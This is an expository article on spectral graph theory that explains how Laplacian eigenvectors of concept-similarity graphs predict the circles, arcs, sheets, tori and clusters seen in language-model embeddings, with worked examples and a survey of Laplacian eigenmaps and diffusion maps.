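# Laplacian eigenvectors of concept-similarity graphs as a prediction of embedding geometry

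## Graphs, Laplacians and what the theory predicts

Each eigenvector of a graph's Laplacian matrix assigns a number to every node, and the slowest-varying eigenvectors assign similar numbers to linked nodes. Several theories of learning use these numbers to predict the shape that a family of related concepts takes inside a neural network or a brain. The shapes that motivate these theories are clearest in language models, where the internal vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and those for historical years lie along a smooth curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from both observations. The same shapes appear in text-trained models of quite different design.

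The proposed explanation starts with a graph that links the concepts, with heavier links between more closely related ones (January and February, 1914 and 1915). The hypothesis is that the graph's slowest-varying eigenvectors are the main coordinates of the concepts inside the network, so that a ring of months becomes a circle and a chain of years becomes an arc. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this for transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that memorize the edges of a graph. They suggest that the learned vectors correspond to eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, perhaps only to the slowest-varying ones, which they call the "top" eigenvectors.

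### Vectors, graphs and matrices

An embedding vector is the list of numbers that represents an item inside a network. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, so the twelve months are twelve points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually examine such points with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first subtracts the average of the points (centring), then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The circle of months appears when the points are plotted along the first two directions.

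The graph's nodes are the concepts, numbered 1 to n, and the edge between nodes i and j has a positive weight wᵢⱼ that is large when the two concepts are closely related. The adjacency matrix A holds these weights, with zeros where there is no edge. The degree dᵢ of node i is the sum of the weights of its edges, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. Dividing each row of A by the node's degree gives the random-walk matrix P = D⁻¹A, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a walker at node i moves to node j in the next step. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, warns that authors disagree about which matrix to call the Laplacian. The literature also uses the name for I − P and for the symmetric form I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.

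Assigning a number to every node gives a vector x. Multiplying x by L replaces the number at node i with the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ). An eigenvector is a vector v that L only scales, so Lv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Koren (2005), in *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*, interprets λ in a way that is easiest to see with I − P, where each node's value differs from the weighted average of its neighbours' values by exactly λ times its own value. If λ is small, every node's value is close to that average.

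### Eigenvectors as the smoothest assignments

The standard measure of how smoothly x varies over the graph is the number xᵀLx, the vector times L times the vector again. Since L = D − A, it equals Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ² minus Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. An edge between i and j adds wᵢⱼ to the degree of both its ends, so it puts wᵢⱼxᵢ² + wᵢⱼxⱼ² into the first sum. It enters the second sum once in each order, as 2wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. Subtracting leaves a perfect square for each edge:

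xᵀLx = Σ (over edges) wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

This is the Dirichlet energy, which is never negative and is small when strongly linked nodes have similar values. When each node has an embedding vector instead of a single value, the energies of the separate entries add up, and the squared difference becomes the squared distance between two vectors. Definitions vary by a factor of two. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sums over ordered pairs of nodes, which counts every edge twice and doubles the value. Lall's *Graph Embeddings and Spectral Methods* also sums over ordered pairs but puts a ½ in front. The factor matters only when comparing published energies, since doubling an energy does not change which values minimize it.

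The vector x = 0 trivially minimizes the energy, so we require x to have length one. Because L is symmetric, it has n orthogonal unit eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λₙ. Any unit vector x can be written as c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ with c₁² + … + cₙ² = 1. The cross terms vanish, so its energy is c₁²λ₁ + … + cₙ²λₙ. This weighted average of the eigenvalues is lowest when all the weight is on λ₁, so the minimizer is v₁, with energy λ₁. If we also require x to be orthogonal to v₁, then c₁ = 0 and the minimizer is v₂, with energy λ₂. Repeating this step gives all the eigenvectors in order. Koren, who traces their use as drawing coordinates to work by Hall in 1970, proves that the first few also minimize the total energy when all the axes are chosen together. The graph's spectral embedding uses these eigenvectors, except v₁, as coordinates for the nodes.

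Eigenvectors with small λ are called low-frequency, by analogy with slow waves. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the analogy on a random sensor network, where the number of edges across which an eigenvector changes sign tends to rise with its eigenvalue.

The prediction omits v₁ because it gives every concept the same coordinate. An assignment that gives every node the same value has zero energy, and on a connected graph no other assignment does, since any edge with unequal ends adds energy. So v₁ is constant and λ₁ = 0. PCA removes v₁ automatically, because subtracting the mean removes the constant component. The first principal component should then match v₂, called the Fiedler vector, and the second should match v₃. Park and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for representations that minimize the Dirichlet energy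 while keeping a minimum amount of spread along several axes. Without these minimums, the energy is lowest when all the concepts collapse onto a single point. In the theorem, the minimums, which do not depend on the graph, determine how large each component is.

On a regular graph, where all degrees are equal, L, A, P and the normalized Laplacians share the same eigenvectors, though A and P rank them in the reverse order. When degrees are unequal, the eigenvectors depend on the matrix. The constant vector is an eigenvector of L and I − P, but the symmetric normalized Laplacian instead has one with entries √dᵢ, which centring only partly removes. Dividing entry i of each of its eigenvectors by √dᵢ gives the eigenvectors of P, including the constant vector. The others average to zero only when each node is weighted by its degree, so centring shifts them slightly.

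Another problem arises when two eigenvalues are equal, because the minimization then fixes a plane but not the axes within it. The lecture notes *Spectral Graph Drawing* include a ring of four nodes for which λ₂ = λ₃ = 2. Going round the ring, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors, and so is every nonzero linear combination of the two. *The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) shows that larger rings also have such pairs, each consisting of a cosine and a sine. A predicted circle may therefore be rotated by any angle, and a test that compares one principal component with one eigenvector can show a poor match even when the two planes coincide.

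### A chain of four concepts

A chain of four concepts, say four successive decades with links of weight 1, is small enough to solve on paper. Its Laplacian is

```
 1  −1   0   0
−1   2  −1   0
 0  −1   2  −1
 0   0  −1   1
```

The chain looks the same from either end, so we can find its antisymmetric eigenvectors (a, b, −b, −a) and symmetric eigenvectors (a, b, b, a) separately. In the antisymmetric case, the first two rows of Lv = λv give a − b = λa and −a + 3b = λb. Eliminating b gives λ² − 4λ + 2 = 0, so λ is 2 − √2 or 2 + √2. In the symmetric case, the same rows give a − b = λa and −a + b = λb, so λ is 0 or 2.

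| Eigenvalue | Entries, up to a common factor | Sign changes along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.586 | 0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 |
| 3.414 | 0.383, −0.924, 0.924, −0.383 | 3 |

Strang gives the general formula for a chain of N nodes. Counting j and k from zero, entry j of eigenvector k is cos((j + ½)kπ/N), and the eigenvalue is 2 − 2cos(kπ/N).

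The Fiedler vector puts the four decades in the right order but spaces them unevenly, with outer gaps of 0.541 and a middle gap of 0.765. Equally spaced values (3, 1, −1, −3) have energy 12 and squared length 20, a ratio of 0.6, slightly above the minimum of 0.586. Using the eigenvector with λ = 2 as a vertical axis raises both ends of the chain above its middle and bends the straight line into a U, the predicted counterpart of the curved line of years. The degrees here are 1, 2, 2, 1, so the choice of matrix already affects the result. The slowest non-constant vector of P is (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), whereas the Fiedler vector of L, rescaled to the same ends, is (1, 0.414, −0.414, −1).

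### Spectral filters

A learning process typically builds, often only implicitly, a matrix of concept similarities other than L, and PCA recovers the eigenvectors of that matrix. The theories can still use the Laplacian because many such matrices are functions of L or P. If Lv = λv, then L²v = λ²v. More generally, v is an eigenvector of any polynomial in L and of the exponential of L, with its eigenvalue changed from λ to some h(λ). The function h is the spectral filter. *Average Consensus by Graph Filtering* (2018) defines it as a real-valued function on the Laplacian's set of eigenvalues, or spectrum, and adds that a polynomial filter of degree M combines each node's value only with values at most M steps away. P has eigenvalues μ = 1 − λ, where λ is now an eigenvalue of I − P. Taking t steps of a random walk corresponds to Pᵗ, so its filter is μᵗ.

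The filter h sets the size of each coordinate. If the inner products between a network's vectors form the matrix h(L), then after centring, the coordinates are the non-constant eigenvectors vₖ, each multiplied by √h(λₖ). Each coordinate's share of the variance is then proportional to h(λₖ). Karkada and colleagues start from a result of the same form for word embeddings, in which the learned coordinates are eigenvectors of a normalized co-occurrence matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value.

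The chain of four shows how much the filter can matter. Shuman and colleagues' tutorial gives the heat kernel h(λ) = e^(−5λ) as an example. With that filter, the Fiedler vector holds 99.9% of the variance, and the decades lie almost exactly on a straight line. With e^(−λ), its share is 77% and the U is clearly visible. With e^(−0.1λ), its share is 38%, and a two-dimensional plot would leave out more than a quarter of the variation. The graph and its eigenvectors are the same in all three cases. A filter that rises with λ would put the fastest-varying eigenvectors first, and linked concepts would land far apart in the plot. Each theory therefore has to show that its own process has a filter that falls as λ grows, at least over the part of the spectrum that dominates the plot.

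Often the similarity matrix is only close to a function of L. If the relatedness of two months depends only on the time between them, the matrix is exactly a function of the ring's Laplacian. For a chain, the ends make this only approximate. Suppose relatedness falls by a constant factor ρ with every step, so that nodes i and j have similarity ρ^|i−j|. Karkada and colleagues find roughly this pattern for years in text. Strang recalls that Ahmed, Natarajan and Rao introduced the chain's cosines in 1974 as approximations to the eigenvectors of this matrix. The cosines do not depend on ρ, and they come close to the true eigenvectors when ρ is near 1.

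### Shape, cause and use

Papers on this subject tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the concepts have the predicted shape, that training produces the shape for the reason the theory gives, and that the network uses the shape to compute its answers.

Shape is the easiest prediction to check. Park and colleagues prompted a language model with random walks over graphs of unrelated words, then compared the first two principal components of the words' vectors with the matching eigenvectors. The cosine between them, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.95 for a square grid and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice.

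The cause is much harder to establish, because many processes keep the same slow eigenvectors and a circle of months is compatible with all of them. Telling them apart requires either the relative sizes of the components, which depend on the filter, or an experiment on the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues ran such an experiment, deleting every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, so direct links between months cannot be the whole cause. They attribute the circle to the many seasonal words, such as "ski", that link the months indirectly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also find the geometry but are unsure what causes it.

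To test whether a model uses the shape, a researcher has to alter it and see how the output changes. Park and colleagues moved a word's internal vector along the first two principal components to the position of another word on a ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the move. Moving the vector along the third component as well raised the figure to 77%. They conclude that the components have "some" causal role, and the gain from the third suggests that the model also uses directions outside the plane in which the ring appears.

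## The shapes predicted for rings, chains, grids, communities and trees

Most of the predicted shapes come from a few simple graphs whose eigenvectors we can find by hand. We start with the ring because folding a ring gives a chain, and combining rings or chains gives grids, tori and cubes. Every link has weight 1 unless otherwise stated.

### Rings

*Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications* (Spielman, 2004) suggests finding a ring's eigenvectors by drawing it. If the n nodes are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each node's two neighbours lie at an angle of 2π/n on either side of it, so their positions add up to the node's own position multiplied by 2cos(2π/n). Multiplying by the Laplacian L gives twice the node's position minus this sum, which is the node's position multiplied by 2 − 2cos(2π/n). The horizontal coordinates cos(2πj/n) and the vertical coordinates sin(2πj/n) are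 therefore both eigenvectors, with the same eigenvalue.

The same argument holds if the drawing goes round the circle k times before it closes, so the eigenvalues are 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), with a cosine and a sine eigenvector for each k between 0 and n/2. Strang points out that when n is even, the vector that alternates between 1 and −1 has eigenvalue 4 and no partner.

The eigenvalue is also the squared distance between consecutive nodes in the drawing. For the seven days of the week:

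| Turns round the circle (k) | Eigenvalue | Angle from one day to the next | Distance from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 | 51.4° | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.445 | 102.9° | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3.802 | 154.3° | 1.95 |

The first pair of eigenvectors puts the days in calendar order around a circle. The second pair uses the same seven positions but places each day two positions after the last, so Tuesday is two positions from Monday, Wednesday four and Thursday six, and Friday falls between Monday and Tuesday. Lines joining successive days form a seven-pointed star. The third pair places successive days three positions apart, which gives a sharper star. For the twelve months, the second pair puts January and July at the same point and traces a hexagon twice, because 12 is divisible by 2.

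The star usually holds much less of the variance than the circle. With the filter e^(−λ), the circle of days holds 81% and the star 15%. Park and colleagues also show a star of weekdays, but it has a different origin. Their prompt linked non-neighbouring days into a new ring, and the star appears when they draw the new links on the old calendar circle.

Rotating or reflecting the circle preserves the order of the concepts. *Generalized Laplacian in Spectral Seriation on Manifold Data* (2026) describes how to recover this order from noisy points on a closed curve by scaling each point of the two-dimensional embedding to length one and sorting the points by angle.

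### Chains

Folding a ring of 2n nodes flat, so that node j lies on top of node 2n − 1 − j, gives a chain of n nodes. If an eigenvector of the ring has equal values at the two nodes in each folded pair, its values on one layer form an eigenvector of the chain. Nodes in the middle keep both neighbours. Each end node loses one, but that neighbour was its folded partner and had the same value, so the lost difference was zero. Spielman uses this folding to derive the chain's eigenvalues from the ring's. Each pair of ring eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue has one combination that gives folded partners equal values, and on one layer these combinations are the cosine vectors of Strang's formula. Their eigenvalues are all different, so a chain's axes can flip but cannot rotate into one another.

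With θ = π(j + ½)/n, the first coordinate of each node is x = cos θ and the second is y = cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, every node lies on the parabola y = 2x² − 1. A filter stretches the two axes by different amounts, but the curve remains a parabola. The third coordinate is cos 3θ = 4x³ − 3x, which adds an S-shaped bend. The chain is therefore a twisted curve in three dimensions, and a flat plot shows only its projection.

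A strongly bent chain can look like a ring with a gap, but the variances along the first two axes help to tell them apart. In a ring of twelve, the first two eigenvalues are both 0.268, so every filter gives the two axes equal variance. In a chain of twelve, the eigenvalues are 0.068 and 0.268, so a filter that falls with λ always gives the first axis more variance.

The chain also forms a parabola under the normalized Laplacian. *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph*, the opening chapter of Chung's textbook on spectral graph theory, gives the chain's normalized eigenvalues as 1 − cos(πk/(n − 1)). The matching eigenvectors of P are cos(πkj/(n − 1)), which satisfy the same identity. The nodes stay on the same curve but shift along it, which puts the two end nodes exactly at its tips.

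Statisticians knew this curve long before anyone looked for it in neural networks. Ecologists and archaeologists call it a horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyses why it appears, using a model of equally spaced points on a line. Given the exact distances between the points, multidimensional scaling returns a straight line. The paper replaces each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d for near neighbours but levels off for distant points, and the line bends into a horseshoe. The bend appears whenever similarity is reliable only for near neighbours, so it isn't evidence that the concepts differ in a second property besides their order.

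The extra coordinates still help recover the order of the nodes. The nodes lie close to a curve in several dimensions, so an algorithm can order them by following the curve. *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (2018) reports that this is more robust than relying on a single eigenvector.

### Uneven links and uneven spacing

Real concepts seldom have equal links. For a chain, a short calculation shows what happens. Add up the rows of Lv = λv for all the nodes to the left of some link. Every difference within that group appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the difference across the link itself:

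(weight of the link) × (gap across it) = λ × (sum of the values to its left)

The gap is small near the ends because few values enter the sum, which is why the four decades in the earlier example crowded together at the ends. The gap also grows as the link gets weaker. If the middle link of that chain has weight 0.1, the Fiedler vector becomes (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and the middle gap takes up 90% of the chain's width, compared with 41% when all the weights are 1. If the middle link has weight 10, the vector is (1, 0.05, −0.05, −1) and the two middle decades almost coincide. Similarly, when concepts are unevenly spaced and link weights fall with distance, close neighbours crowd together and sparse stretches widen.

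None of this changes the order of the items. *Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026) notes that sorting by the Fiedler vector recovers a linear order exactly when the similarity matrix has Robinson structure, meaning that similarity never rises as two items move further apart in the order. A chain with any positive weights satisfies this condition. For graphs in general, the method is only a heuristic that tends to put strongly linked nodes near each other.

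On a ring, uneven links separate the paired eigenvalues and so fix the axes. Take the four seasons and weaken only the link between winter and spring. One eigenvector, (1, −1, −1, 1) for spring, summer, autumn and winter, keeps its eigenvalue of 2 throughout. The other changes as follows:

| Weight of the winter–spring link | Eigenvalue | Spring, summer, autumn, winter | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
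| 1 | 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | square |
| 0.5 | 1.382 | 1.618, 1, −1, −1.618 | square opened on one side |
| 0 | 0.586 | 2.414, 1, −1, −2.414 | the U of a chain |

No sharp boundary separates a circle from an arc, so a measured shape between the two may come from a ring with one weak link.

### Grids, cylinders and tori

In a grid, each node has a column position a and a row position b, and is linked to the nodes one step away horizontally or vertically. If x is an eigenvector of the horizontal chain with eigenvalue λ, and y is an eigenvector of the vertical chain with eigenvalue μ, then giving each node the value x(a)y(b) produces an eigenvector of the grid with eigenvalue λ + μ. This is because y(b) is constant along a row, so the differences between a node's value and those of its horizontal neighbours add up to λ times the node's value. Similarly, x(a) is constant along a column, so the vertical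 differences add up to μ times the node's value. Spielman proves this result for any two graphs combined in this way.

The smallest eigenvalues of the 4×4 grid are sums of pairs of eigenvalues of the chain of four. They are 0, 0.586 (twice), 1.172 (once) and 2 (twice). The two eigenvectors at 0.586 are the column position and the row position, each measured by the chain's Fiedler vector, and plotting one against the other gives a square sheet. Because their eigenvalues are equal, the sheet can appear at any rotation. If it is rotated by 45°, its first axis measures the sum of the row and column positions, and the cosine between this axis and the column vector is only 0.71, even though the grid is perfect. The eigenvector at 1.172 is the product of the two positions. As a third coordinate, it raises two opposite corners and lowers the other two, which makes the sheet a saddle. The pair at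 2 then bends the sheet along its rows and columns, as a chain bends.

The sheet is compressed at its edges, just as the chain of four is at its ends. Park and colleagues found that the grid in their language model was narrower at the periphery, and they attributed this to the random walk visiting the outer words less often. Some narrowing would appear even if every word were equally frequent, because the eigenvectors of an open grid are already compressed at the edges. A rectangle more than twice as long as it is wide does not give a sheet in its first two coordinates, because both vary only along its length.

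An open grid never gives a torus, despite the common shorthand "grids give tori". A torus requires a grid that wraps round in both directions, so that stepping off the right edge leads back to the left edge and stepping off the top leads back to the bottom. If only one direction wraps, the shape is a cylinder, with two coordinates for the circle and one for the length.

The torus needs four coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each direction. For example, the 84 combinations of a month and a weekday form a torus when each is linked to those one step away in either month or weekday. The smallest non-zero eigenvalues are 0.268 twice, from the months, and 0.753 twice, from the weekdays. If the filter falls as the eigenvalue rises, a plot of the first two components shows a single circle of months, with all seven weekdays of each month on the same point. The circle of weekdays appears in the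 third and fourth components. A three-dimensional plot leaves out the fourth, which flattens this circle into a line. Tuesday and Sunday then coincide if the third component's axis runs through Monday.

The doughnut in three-dimensional space is a different embedding. It uses products of the two circles' coordinates, and for months and weekdays those products have eigenvalue 1.021, which is larger than either circle's own. When both directions have the same length, the eigenvalues no longer separate the two circles. A wrapped 4×4 grid has the eigenvalue 2 four times, so the axes can rotate in four dimensions and a flat plot may show the torus from any angle. An open room is not a wrapped grid, so the toroidal activity of grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced places) needs some other source of periodicity.

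### Binary attributes

The product rule also covers concepts defined by yes-or-no attributes. "King", "queen", "man" and "woman" differ in royalty and gender. Linking the words that differ in exactly one attribute gives a square, and doing the same with d attributes gives a d-dimensional cube with 2^d nodes. Each attribute contributes a two-node chain with eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and eigenvalues 0 and 2. Every eigenvector of the cube is a product of these, so all its entries are 1 or −1. If k of the factors are (1, −1), the eigenvalue is 2k. Chung's chapter gives the normalized value, 2k/d, and the number of eigenvectors for each k. With three attributes, there are three at k = 1, three at k = 2 and one at k = 3.

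The d slowest-varying non-constant eigenvectors are the attributes, which place the concepts at the corners of a cube. Changing gender then shifts a word by the same vector whether or not the word is royal, so "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram. Rotating the cube or projecting it flat preserves the parallelogram, although projection can change its angles and side lengths. If royalty and gender have different link weights, their eigenvalues differ and the principal components line up with individual attributes, which they need not do when the weights are equal.

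The next eigenvector of the square, royalty times gender, is 1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two. It moves one pair above the plane and the other below it, so the parallelogram no longer closes exactly. With a filter of e^(−λ), this direction has 6% of the variance. For good analogies between word vectors, the filter must therefore keep the individual attributes and suppress their combinations.

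Four seasons in a ring and four words with two binary attributes form the same graph, so we cannot tell from a square of four points whether a network has learned a cycle or two independent attributes. We can tell with larger sets, because a ring always needs two coordinates, while a cube of binary attributes needs one for each attribute.

### Communities

A graph with communities has K groups of concepts, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. If there are no links between groups, any assignment that is constant within each group has zero energy, so the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 once per group, as Spielman shows. Removing the constant vector leaves K − 1 coordinates, in which all the concepts in a group lie at a single point. Groups of equal size are equally far apart, so they form a regular simplex: two points for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron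 for four. The distance between groups of sizes p and q is √(1/p + 1/q), so a small group lies further out than large ones.

Weak links between groups raise the K − 1 shared zero eigenvalues slightly and barely change the shape. With three groups of four concepts, weights of 1 inside groups and 0.05 between every pair of concepts in different groups, the eigenvalues are 0, then 0.6 twice, then 4.4 nine times. The wide gap between 0.6 and 4.4 is characteristic of communities. If only a few members of a group have links to another group, those members move slightly towards it, as the middle two nodes did in the chain with a weak middle link.

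A graph that links each of n concepts equally to every other is the extreme case of one concept per group. All its n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues equal n, so no non-constant eigenvector varies more slowly across the graph than any other, and a plot of two components has no preferred shape.

Communities often have internal structure. Diaconis and colleagues applied their method to the votes of 401 members of the 2005 United States House of Representatives on 669 roll calls. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Their model predicts that members lie along each curve in order of ideology, but the most extreme members sat slightly inside the tips.

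### Trees

A balanced tree contains communities within communities. Suppose a tree of seven concepts has "animal" at the root, "mammal" and "bird" below it, and "dog", "cat", "robin" and "owl" as the leaves. The non-constant eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, 0.268, has the value 0 at "animal", 0.732 at "mammal", and 1 at "dog" and "cat". Its values are −0.732 at "bird" and −1 at "robin" and "owl". The first axis therefore separates the mammals from the birds, which is the coarsest split in the tree.

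The next eigenvalue is 1, and it occurs twice. One eigenvector gives "dog" the value 1, "cat" −1 and everything else 0. The other does the same for "robin" and "owl". Spielman shows that any two leaves with the same parent produce such an eigenvector. The eigenvector after these finer splits has eigenvalue 1.586. It separates the root and the two middle concepts from the leaves, which distinguishes general terms from specific ones.

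A plot of two components cannot show all of these splits. Because the two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, the second component can be any mixture of them. It may separate "dog" from "cat" but place "robin" and "owl" at the same point. That overlap would not be evidence that the network represents those two identically.

Deeper trees follow the same order. With one more generation, the root split has eigenvalue 0.097, the two splits below it have 0.268, and the splits between sibling leaves have 1. When each parent has q children, a split takes q − 1 axes and places the children's branches at the corners of a simplex. Scarabotti's *The Discrete Sine Transform and the Spectrum of the Finite q-ary Tree* derives eigenvectors of this kind for balanced trees of any size. Within each branch of a split, their values depend only on the level, and across sibling branches they sum to zero. The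 paper uses the adjacency matrix A, whose eigenvalues differ from those of L, but the pattern follows from the tree's symmetry and holds for both. Unbalanced trees lack that symmetry, and a large or weakly attached branch can take the first axis regardless of its place in the hierarchy. Tests on word hierarchies therefore need the eigenvectors of the actual tree.

### The predicted shapes side by side

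| Graph | Slowest non-constant eigenvectors | Visible shape | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | One cosine and one sine | Circle | 2 |
| Chain | cos θ, then cos 2θ | Parabola, or a nearly straight line if the filter is steep | 1 for the order, 2 for the bend |
| Open grid, roughly square | Column position and row position | Sheet compressed at its edges | 2 |
| Grid wrapped in one direction | Cosine and sine for one direction, a chain vector for the other | Cylinder | 3 |
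| Grid wrapped in both directions | Cosine and sine for each direction | Torus | 4 |
| Cube of d binary attributes | One vector of 1s and −1s per attribute | Corners of a cube, with parallelograms | d |
| K communities | Nearly constant values within each group | Clusters at the corners of a simplex | K − 1 |
| Balanced binary tree | Coarse splits, then finer ones | Clusters that divide into smaller clusters | 1 for each branching point |

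## Laplacian eigenmaps, diffusion maps and spectral clustering

Data analysts compute Laplacian eigenvectors to plot high-dimensional data in a few dimensions or to sort it into groups. Von Luxburg traces the practice to 1973, when Donath and Hoffman proposed dividing a graph by the eigenvectors of its adjacency matrix and Fiedler proposed using what is now called the Fiedler vector. Later methods differ mainly in how they weight the edges and scale the eigenvectors.

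### Laplacian eigenmaps

A photograph with n × n pixels is a point in a space of n² dimensions. If many photographs show the same object under fixed lighting and only the camera moves, the points can vary in only as many ways as the camera can. They therefore lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, called a manifold. Belkin and Niyogi (2003), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, give this example and a method for finding coordinates on such a surface:

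1. Link two points if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, or if either is among the N nearest neighbours of the other. A fixed distance is hard to choose and often leaves the graph in several pieces.
2. Give each link the weight exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/t), known as the heat kernel, where t sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A simpler option is to give every link a weight of 1.
3. Solve Ly = λDy, discard the constant solution, and use the next m solutions as coordinates.

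Dividing both sides of the equation by D gives (I − P)y = λy, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of the random-walk matrix P.

The matrix D appears in the constraint that keeps the embedding from collapsing onto a single point. Belkin and Niyogi require yᵀDy = 1, which fixes the scale, and yᵀD1 = 0, which excludes the constant vector 1. For m coordinates, they make the vectors the columns of a matrix Y and require YᵀDY = I. Every axis then has the same spread and no axis can copy another, so the points cannot collapse into fewer than m dimensions. As a spectral filter, this gives equal size to the m non-constant eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and zero to the rest. The method therefore fixes the relative spread of an eigenmap's axes, so that spread carries no information about the data.

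Belkin and Niyogi tested the method on 2,000 random points from a "swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The eigenmap unrolled the sheet and kept neighbours together, but it did not preserve distances.

### The limit for densely sampled surfaces

A smooth surface has a Laplacian, the Laplace–Beltrami operator. The operator's eigenfunctions are the smoothest functions on the surface, in that they minimize the average squared gradient, just as graph eigenvectors minimize the squared differences across links. On a circle, the operator is minus the second derivative with respect to the angle θ, and its eigenfunctions are cos kθ and sin kθ, with eigenvalue k².

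The Laplacian of the ring of twelve months is already close to that of a continuous circle. Its first three distinct non-zero eigenvalues are 0.268, 1 and 2. Dividing them by the squared angle between neighbours, (2π/12)², gives 0.98, 3.65 and 7.30, compared with 1, 4 and 9 for the circle. With 100 nodes, the third value rises to 8.97. The slowest-varying eigenvectors converge first, so a predicted circle hardly depends on how many concepts lie along it.

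The heat kernel extends this to other surfaces. If f is the temperature at each point of a surface, the Laplace–Beltrami operator gives the rate at which each point cools. After a short time, the temperature at a point is roughly a Gaussian-weighted average of the earlier temperatures around it. Applied to f, the operator therefore gives approximately f minus this average, divided by the elapsed time. Replacing the average over the surface with an average over sampled points gives I − P, up to a constant factor.

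Belkin and Niyogi left open whether the eigenvectors converge, a question later work has largely settled. *Convergence of Manifold Filter-Combine Networks* (2024) includes a numerical example on a sphere, where the first three non-zero eigenvalues of the graph converge to one value and the next five to another, matching the sphere's own spectrum. Convergence is slow in high dimensions. For nearest-neighbour graphs on a d-dimensional surface, *Improved convergence rate of kNN graph Laplacians* (2024) gives an expected eigenvector error of order N^(−2/(d+6)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is now the number of points. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and 256 times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

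### Uneven sampling and the α-normalization

Belkin and Niyogi assumed that the points cover the surface evenly. *Graph Laplacians and their convergence on random neighborhood graphs* shows that the graph Laplacian approaches the plain Laplace–Beltrami operator only in that case. Otherwise the limit depends on the density of the points. In a graph that links all points within a fixed distance, a random walker at the edge of a crowded region tends to drift into it because more of its neighbours are on that side.

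Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, introduce a parameter α that controls this drift. They estimate the density at each point by the sum of its edge weights, qᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, and replace each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ/(qᵢqⱼ)^α. They then compute new degrees and a new random-walk matrix from the adjusted weights. If Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator and q the true density, their limit theorem rearranges to

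f → Δf − 2(1 − α) ∇(log q) · ∇f

The second term is the drift, which has full strength at α = 0, the ordinary random walk, and vanishes at α = 1. Coifman and Lafon illustrate the difference with points spread unevenly along closed curves in three dimensions. At α = 0, the first two eigenvectors gave a loop with corners where the points were dense. At α = 1, they gave a perfect circle, with the points spaced as they were along the original curve.

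Removing the density is not always desirable. In some physical systems, dense regions correspond to low-energy states, and Coifman and Lafon recommend α = ½ for studying the dynamics of such systems.

The effect of density also depends on how the analyst links the points. *An Analysis of the Convergence of Graph Laplacians* (2011) derives a limit that includes the neighbourhood radius and edge weights as well as the density. For an unweighted nearest-neighbour graph on a curve, this limit reverses the distortion. Every point has about the same number of links however close its neighbours are, so the map spaces the points almost evenly, which stretches the crowded parts of the curve.

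In a graph of words, frequency can distort the weights in a similar way. If wᵢⱼ counts how often two words occur together, common words have large weights with almost every other word. Setting α = 1 divides each count by the totals for both words. Up to a constant factor, the result is the ratio of the observed count to the count expected by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) that many word embeddings rely on.

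### Diffusion maps

Coifman and Lafon also give the eigenvectors sizes that have a meaning. Suppose one random walker starts at node i and another at node j. If pₜ(i,u) is the probability that the first is at node u after t steps, the diffusion distance between i and j is given by

Dₜ(i,j)² = Σᵤ (pₜ(i,u) − pₜ(j,u))² / π(u)

Here π(u) is the degree of u divided by the sum of all degrees. The distance is small when many short paths join i and j. One spurious link can greatly shorten the shortest path between two nodes, but it has much less effect on the diffusion distance, which depends on all paths of length t.

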